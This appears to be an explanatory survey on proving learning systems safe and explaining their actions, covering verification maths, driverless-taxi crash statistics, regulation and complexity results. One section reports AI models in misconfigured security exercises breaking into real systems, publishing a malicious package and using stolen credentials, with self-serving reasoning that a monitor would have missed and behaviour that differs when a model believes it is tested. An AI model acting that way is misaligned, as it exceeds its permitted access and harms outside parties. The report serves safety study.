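# Formal Verification and Human-Readable Explanation of Autonomous Learning Systems

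## What it means to prove a learning system safe and to explain its actions

An autonomous learning system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step and learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error. Driverless cars, inspection drones and some industrial robots are examples. Most contain a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on the training examples match what its makers wanted.

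An autonomous learning system that can hurt someone raises the questions of whether its makers can show that it will never do certain things, and whether anyone can explain why it acted as it did. Formal verification addresses the first question by proving, through mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Explainable AI addresses the second by trying to account for the system's outputs in terms a person can use. Researchers in both fields use words like "safe", "proved" and "explanation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and much confusion comes from mixing the technical and everyday meanings.

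### A car that learned to brake

An imaginary car has one trained network. Ten times a second, the network receives two numbers, the distance to the obstacle ahead and the car's speed, and outputs either "brake" or "hold speed". The rule that maps observations to actions is the car's *policy*. Engineers produced this policy by training the network on recordings of careful drivers, not by writing the rule themselves.

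A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the car never touches the obstacle". The term goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which paired it with "liveness", the requirement that something good eventually happens. A car that never leaves its garage satisfies this safety property but fails the liveness requirement that it eventually reach its destination.

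A proof needs a mathematical statement, so engineers translate the plain-English requirement into a *specification*, which states the property in mathematics and the conditions under which it must hold. Here the conditions might be that the obstacle stands still, that the car travels at no more than 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and that it starts with enough room to stop. The room it needs depends on the physics in the *world model*, the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof assumes. Suppose that in this model the brakes reduce the car's speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the car then stops within v²/12 metres, which is 33.3 metres at 20 metres per second.

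The proof uses the margin, m = d − v²/12, which is the distance left over after a full stop when the obstacle is at distance d. If the car brakes, the margin does not shrink, because the stopping distance falls at least as fast as the actual distance does. If the car holds its speed for a tenth of a second, the margin shrinks by 0.1v. So a car that starts with a positive margin always keeps one, provided the network outputs "brake" whenever m is 0.1v or less. This condition concerns only the network's inputs and outputs: for every speed in the range, and every distance between v²/12 and v²/12 + 0.1v, the output must be "brake". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of the problem: whenever the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another.

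A *counterexample* is a concrete input or run that breaks the specification. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second, 17 metres from an obstacle, needs 16.3 metres to stop with the weakest brakes the model allows, so it must brake now. If the network outputs "hold speed", the car will be 15.6 metres from the obstacle at the next decision and will hit it at about 3 metres per second even if it brakes from then on. One such pair of speed and distance is enough to prove that the network breaks the specification, and engineers can replay it.

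The program that looks for proofs and counterexamples is a verifier. It is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers either "proved" or "counterexample". A program that prints "don't know" every time is perfectly sound, and useless. Practical tools often give up some completeness for speed. Liu and colleagues describe methods that compute a set of outputs somewhat larger than the network can really produce. If even the larger set contains only allowed outputs, the property holds. If it spills over, the alarm may be false. (Usage varies a little here: *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires of a sound verifier that its counterexamples be genuine.)

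Soundness is the property of a verifier that matters most to a safety engineer. Even when a verifier's algorithm is sound on paper, bugs in the software that implements it can make the tool unsound. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for verifiers, was created for this reason.

The world model can also be wrong. If a wet road halves the deceleration that the theorem assumes, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop from top speed and crashes, even though the theorem is still true.

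### Tests, estimates and proofs

A test establishes only that the cases tried have passed, so testing can prove a function correct only if the function has finitely many inputs and all of them are tried. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* offers this as a small correction to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. If the imaginary car's sensors round distance to the centimetre and speed to the centimetre per second, the specification covers only about 200,000 pairs of numbers, and a laptop can try them all. If the input is instead a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, each with three channels of 256 levels, there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible inputs, far too many to try.

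Engineers can search in simulation for disturbances that make a system fail, which is called falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes this from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is good at finding bugs. But finding none does not guarantee that the system is safe, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, their survey of learned robot controllers.

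A statistical estimate establishes that failures are probably rarer than some rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To claim the rate with the usual 95% confidence, the car needs about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also assumes that future conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may grow more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles much weaker evidence.

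A proof rules out failure in every case the model covers. A low failure rate is not enough when an adversary is searching for an input that causes failure, but a proof protects against this for inputs inside the specification. The proof applies only to the model, however, so the safety of a real car on the road still has to be estimated. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is about 96.5% for an hour's driving. The true probability may be much higher, because most errors in the model will not cause a collision. Estimating ε still requires data from tests.

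### What is different about a trained network

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always finishes with the right answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes how he split the program into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined the facts. Proofs about neural networks follow the same pattern, but the individual pieces no longer mean anything to the person writing the proof. A hand-written braking program has a line that compares distance with stopping distance, and a reader can see what the line is for. A trained network has thousands or millions of multiplications and additions, with simple cut-offs between them, and no single operation is about braking.

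Turing also had a mathematical definition of the factorial, so he could prove that his program implemented it faithfully, which Albarghouthi calls functional correctness. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in a photograph or of a pedestrian, which is why people use trained networks to recognize them. The task is fully specified only by examples, and these cover a tiny part of the possible inputs. It is still possible to prove narrower properties, such as that a small change to an image does not change the answer, or that a robot does not exceed a speed limit near people.

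In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) propose working around the missing definition by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the network. For example, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" mentions neither pixels nor a network. This works well for collisions, because distance can be measured. It works less well for harms that can't be measured. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where even people disagree about the edge cases. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), even ordinary industrial safety requirements for machines with learned parts are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and the unwritten expectations of experts, and rarely come as a complete formal specification.

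A proof about a neural network covers only one set of weights. If the maker retrains the network, or the car keeps learning on the road, the weights change and the proof no longer covers them. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow for future changes in advance or run again, piece by piece, as the system learns.

### Three things called explanation

Suppose the car brakes hard on a street that looks empty, and its supervisor asks why.

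A policy is easiest to explain when it is simple enough to read. The rule "brake when the distance is below v²/12 + 0.1v" needs no separate explanation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an example outside driving, a prototype for hospital emergency triage called DAISY, which applies rules that clinicians wrote to a patient's vital signs and symptoms. Staff can examine how it reached a suggestion, and the clinician makes the final judgement. According to the report, rule-based systems are easier to read and verify, but learned ones usually scale better.

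Some researchers try to combine the advantages of networks and programs by training a network and then building a short program that imitates it. In one method that Manganaris and colleagues survey, a verifier searches for counterexamples to the program's safety, and the algorithm repairs the program whenever it finds one. Researchers have tried program-like policies in grid worlds, on simulated cars and quadrotors that move in two dimensions, and on simulated walking robots. These tasks are much simpler than driving through city traffic using a camera.

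If the policy stays a network, a separate method can produce a *post hoc explanation*, which accounts for a decision after the network has made it. The method might change each input slightly, record how the output changes, and give a reason such as "mostly because the distance was short". This explanation may well be right, but it rests on a few samples near one input, and without proof the supervisor cannot rule out that the network reacted to something else.

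The remaining possibility is an explanation with a proof that it is faithful. If the network also had a rain sensor and a clock as inputs, a proved explanation could state that when the speed is 14 and the distance is 17, the output is "brake" whatever the rain sensor and clock read. If dropping either the speed or the distance would make that statement false, logicians call it an abductive explanation.

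A rule can be easy to read and still be unsafe. The rule "brake when the obstacle is closer than 30 metres" leads to a crash at 20 metres per second, because the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. Readability is valuable because it makes the fault easy to find, but someone still has to check the rule. Conversely, Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee can hold even if the system remains uninterpretable.

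Explanations remain useful even when a system has a strong safety guarantee, because a proof cannot reveal a mistake in its own premises. If the specification left out cyclists, or the proof assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the certificate stays the same. A supervisor who can see why the car acted has some chance of noticing the problem. Seshia and colleagues suggest combining proof and explanation. The design process should extract the assumptions on which the proof depends, and the car should monitor them while driving. The assumptions should also translate into words, so that a human operator learns why the system may be about to fail its specification (for example, "the brakes are giving less than the assumed deceleration"). They reported that extracting such assumptions was feasible only in simple cases.

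### From program proofs to Verified AI

For several decades after Turing, program proof and machine learning had little to do with each other. In 1967, Robert Floyd set out a general method for proving facts about programs that run step by step. Lamport extended it in 1977 to programs with several processes running at once. That same year, Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science. Its notation has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and most specifications of behaviour over time still use it. Model checking came next. A model checker explores every possible run of a finite model and either confirms the specification or prints a run that violates it. Chip makers came to use such methods routinely.

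The Verified AI programme dates from July 2016, when Seshia and colleagues circulated a first version of their paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. They defined the goal as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. They observed that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. All three are hard to write down for learning systems. From this they identified five challenges and proposed a principle for each.

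| Challenge | What it means for the braking car | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything a street may contain, and a model that permits everything produces a flood of false alarms | Identify the assumptions the system relies on, monitor them, and gather data to improve the model |
| Formal specification | No formula defines "pedestrian" | Specify the behaviour of the whole car |
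| Modelling systems that learn | The network has a great many weights, and they may change | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction, and have the learner supply explanations |
| Computational engines | Most tools answer yes or no, while traffic is a matter of probabilities | Develop randomised and quantitative methods for training, testing and verification |
| Correct-by-construction design | Training comes first and checking afterwards | Build the specification into training, and combine checks at design time with checks on the road |

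In the third row, explanation is an aid to the verifier, because a learner that explains its predictions is easier to model. The explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started in 2017 was meant to help users instead. It funded teams to build learning systems that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage. A theorem cannot show that a system meets these goals, because they depend on what its users think.

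Researchers have since extended this goal from cars and drones to AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, ask developers of the most dangerous systems to supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a certificate others can audit. They compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when engineers lacked a deeper theory and about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Failure is easier to define for a bridge, however, than for an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, and allows for a more modest version in which the guarantee covers only some modules and people oversee the rest.

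## What records from deployed systems show about the need for guarantees

Proofs take effort, and engineers do without them for most machines. People who want proofs for learning systems usually argue that as the systems become more numerous, failures that used to be too rare to matter will start to happen, and that as the systems become more capable, some of those failures will do more damage. By late 2026, enough driverless taxis were on the road, and enough AI programs were working for hours on their own, to check this argument against records.

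### Rare failures in large fleets

If an operation fails with probability p and a fleet performs it N times, the operator should expect pN failures. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week with about 4,000 cars. If one ride in a million went badly wrong, Waymo should expect a bad ride every two weeks, while a person taking two rides a day would wait almost 1,400 years on average for one.

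The expected number of failures is pN whether or not they are independent, but independence affects how they are spread over time. If 4,000 cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given night, an average of four break down per night. If the breakdowns are independent, the nightly number is usually close to four and exceeds twelve only about once in ten years. If all the cars always break down together, none break down on about 999 nights out of 1,000, and all 4,000 break down on the other.

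All cars on the same software release run copies of one trained network with the same weights, so the same input produces the same output. If one car misjudges a confusing row of traffic cones, others that meet nearly the same row will tend to make the same mistake. Human drivers react to such a row in different ways, partly because they learned to drive separately.

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone, as Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported. The cars had a road in common as well as their software, so the incident doesn't prove that the network was at fault. The company's recalls are better evidence of shared faults. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December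 2025 after several had passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The June figure is close to the size of the whole fleet. (A repair also reaches every car, which is a real advantage over human drivers.)

Correlation also makes tests less informative. If the outcomes of any two of n trials have correlation ρ, the trials estimate the average failure rate only as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials would. With ρ = 0.01, a night's test of 4,000 cars is about as informative as a test of 98 independent cars.

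### How many miles without a failure

Suppose engineers run n independent trials and see no failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%, because any larger p would make the result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

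In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

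This is the best case because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the same hundred cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers. That figure assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths or injuries before the cars went on sale.

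Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so it takes fewer miles to compare injury rates. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a system's injury rate is no higher than the human rate, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. Waymo has since driven more than 161 million miles, a distance that looked out of reach for the fleets of 2016.

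### What Waymo's record establishes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to the company's published safety data. This total is close to 275 million only by coincidence, and it doesn't show that the cars have nearly matched human drivers on deaths. The fleet's record includes a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal report from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after a driver hit him and fled. If that death counts, the 95% bound becomes about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The human figure also includes deaths in which the other party was to blame, although one could argue that this death shouldn't count against the software. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare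 deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company adjusts the human figure to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises it to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

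The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, has provided an outside check on Waymo's own safety figures. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analyzes crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% below, almost the same as the company's own later figure. Results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

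Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of modern automatic braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent models driven by people. That answers much of the objection, though the human drivers in the study still include drunk and tired ones.

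On city streets, human drivers have, on average, more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as self-driving cars. I see no good statistical reason to doubt that the difference is large.

### Freeways, rare situations and new software

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had too few freeway miles for statistics. The company began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and lists construction and police activity among the things that can differ on a freeway.

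Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites, recalled the fleet in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. The department told CBS News that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May.

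Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone incidents. A count of injury crashes omits cars that enter a closed lane and hit nothing, however close they come to workers. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco was less critical in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He thinks the cars remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

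An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose a taxi meets a closed lane on one trip in 100,000 and mishandles it half the time. That adds only five failures per million trips, which are easy to miss among more common mishaps. If the company then expands to roads where closures are ten times as common, the same software will fail this way ten times as often there.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), argue that a safety analysis should cover every possible disturbance, however unlikely. A disturbance with a probability of 5% may still occur at some point during a long drive. Such an analysis still assumes limits on the disturbances, and Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, in *Assured Autonomy* (2020), warn that any safety argument needs revision when its context changes.

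New software raises a different problem, because earlier versions drove the recorded miles. Waymo mostly pools data from all its releases, since splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. If a new release drives for a month without a death at two million miles a week, the figure that Infobae gives for the fleet, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its death rate at about 34 per 100 million miles, some thirty times the human average. Any stronger claim relies on the assumption that the new release is like the old ones.

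It is often fair to assume that data from different software versions can be pooled. Waymo notes that researchers pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study automatic braking. It also evaluates each release before the cars use it, and treats the road statistics as a later check on that process. But the June recall was supposed to stop the cars from driving into construction zones, and five months later they were doing it again.

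Waymo could not easily have proved that its cars would stay out of closed lanes, because a closed lane, with its cones, signs and perhaps a police car parked across it, is as hard to define mathematically as a pedestrian. Engineers could try to prove something narrower, for example that the car never crosses a line its perception system has marked as closed, but that would not help if the system missed the cones.

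### Longer tasks without supervision

Scale also includes capability, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures with a *time horizon*. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

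A 50% success rate is far below what safety engineers want, and the horizon shrinks quickly when the standard rises. In 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had been equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that real work is messier than test tasks and that models manage much shorter stretches of it. People still give these models long tasks, though, and a model can do damage during a task even if it fails to complete it.

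By the time a supervisor checks the result of a twenty-hour run, hundreds of steps may have built on an odd one. Approving every step would let the supervisor stop the run at the first odd step. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that illustrate this. Its Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

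In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account at PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It then published a package containing malicious code, which fifteen systems installed. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Because each step made the next one possible, a run of a few minutes is unlikely to have gone that far.

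These failures were rare by one count. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. A fourth turned up later in records the first search had missed. But the situation that triggered them was also rare. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of the original incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same model on the same exercise. The model attacked the same real company in all four, as one would expect of copies.

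The models in these tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, and the company reports that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design, rather than through a configuration error, and again took unauthorised actions.

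### Why the investigators needed reasons

In its first account, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their step-by-step reasoning that everything around them was simulated, and the company assumed they believed it. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs.

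The investigators tested the stated reason by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the run, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue. Measurements of the network's internal activity weakly supported this conclusion.

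A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

A model that mistakes the internet for a simulation needs better-isolated tests and clearer instructions, while one that carries on regardless needs different training. An engineer who saw only the list of actions could not tell which repair to make. The written reasoning could even mislead. Anthropic tried out a monitor that reads this reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that no real harm was occurring. The reasoning was, in effect, an explanation without any proof that it was faithful. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether better explanations help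 human supervisors.

The same investigation exposed a weakness in testing. In the rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such a test measures how often a model does harm when it believes it is being tested, but the rate that matters is how often it does harm when it believes its surroundings are real. If the model behaves differently in the two cases, no number of test runs can establish the second rate. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use. A model that can recognise a trial may break that assumption by behaving better because someone may be watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

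### What regulators ask for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that state their limits. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, including by overriding or stopping them. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

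Under the Act as adopted, all three articles were to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for high-risk systems built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for those products. None of the three articles requires a mathematical proof, and none applies directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves mostly to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation rules.

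Aviation authorities come closer to asking for guarantees. Makers of conventional flight software must trace each piece of code to a requirement, but the individual weights in a trained model don't correspond to requirements. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, described this and other gaps in a 2021 report and has since been drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist or work with a human crew. The agency asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide explanations suited to its users. In an earlier study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA examined formal methods as one source of such evidence.

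American oversight of driverless cars relies mainly on records. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute considers this system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. California wants evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it considers letting them back on the freeways.

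### The case for relying on statistics

Many people think that good field statistics are enough, without proofs or explanations of how a system works. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test and then relies on licences, insurance and crash figures rather than proofs about drivers or inspections of their brains. Doctors prescribed lithium and some other valuable medicines for decades based on trials and experience, without a settled account of how they work.

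Delaying deployment also leads to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and so save more people overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them. If regulators had insisted on a full proof before the first driverless ride, there would probably have been several hundred more injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. I find this argument convincing for ordinary city driving.

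The case for relying on track records is weaker where autonomous systems differ from human drivers and medicines. Human drivers make mostly separate mistakes, and they don't all change at once. A drug stays the same molecule after its trial, and a company that changes the molecule has to run new trials. A fleet of self-driving cars can get new software every few weeks, and its cars all share the software's faults. Physics also limits the harm from a single car crash, so regulators can let crashes accumulate and learn from them. An AI program with internet access has no comparable limit, and waiting for enough disasters to estimate their rate would be reckless.

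## What mathematics says can be proved, and at what cost

A proof, if one can be found, would help settle safety questions that track records are too weak or too slow to settle. Logicians call a problem *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. A decidable problem can still be *intractable*, which means that every known algorithm takes impractically long on some cases. Checking a trained network of fixed size is decidable but intractable, while checking arbitrary programs is undecidable. Neither result rules out proofs about particular networks or programs.

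### A logic puzzle inside a network

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns those built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier receives a network, linear constraints on the inputs, and linear constraints that describe bad outputs. It must determine whether any allowed input produces a bad output.

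Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists expect anyone to find such an algorithm.

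The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete puzzle, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". Solving it means finding values that make every clause true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄). Making X₁ true and the others false solves it. The number of possible combinations of values grows from 16 with four variables to about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

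The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of units, called gadgets, do the logic:

- The negation of x is 1 − x.
- A clause with the values a, b and c is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- A last unit adds up the clauses. The "bad output" is a total equal to the number of clauses, which is 3 in the example.

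A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and these break the translation. If every input is 0.5, every negation is 0.5 too, each clause adds up to 1.5, and all the clause gadgets output 1, even if the puzzle has no solution. The proof therefore needs another gadget that forces each input to be 0 or 1. The one in the 2017 paper failed to do this, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. If the specification also requires this gadget to output 0 for every input, the network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Katz and colleagues repaired their own proof in a later version.)

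Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem belongs to NP. As evidence, they used a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that their totals are positive, because nobody had shown that the counterexample itself can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Once the list is fixed, the whole network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming finds a counterexample for that list or shows that there is none. A computer could try every list, so the problem is also decidable. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300-ReLU aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied.

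### What a worst-case result implies

The problem stays hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even with a single layer of ReLUs and one output. In deeper networks, it stays hard even if every weight and constant is one of three numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks where each unit has at most two non-zero inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for a version of the problem with a single input, whose base-4 digits encode all the puzzle's variables.

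However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case across a whole class of networks. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, and a particular network trained to brake or steer may be easy to check. Suppose the imaginary braking car has one layer of 300 ReLUs and two inputs, distance and speed. Each ReLU switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane of distances and speeds. Three hundred lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, so no more than that many of the 2³⁰⁰ lists can occur, and a laptop can check them all. This shortcut fails for a camera image with thousands of inputs, and the number of regions can also become enormous when a network has many layers. Even then, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

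Proving that a network has no faults can be harder than demonstrating that it has one. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running it through the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Most complexity theorists believe that some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof format.

### Rice's theorem

A network of fixed size always finishes after a fixed number of steps, but a program with loops may run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

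*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar argument about safety. Suppose a verifier could correctly judge every program as safe or unsafe. A programmer could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "safe", and behaves if it is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists.

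In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of Turing's result. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates the reason with a program that first runs some other, harmless program and then calls an unsafe function. The unsafe call happens only if the other program stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve Turing's halting problem.

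Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it computes it. For example, *Rice's theorem* on the Alignment Forum notes that anyone can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps.

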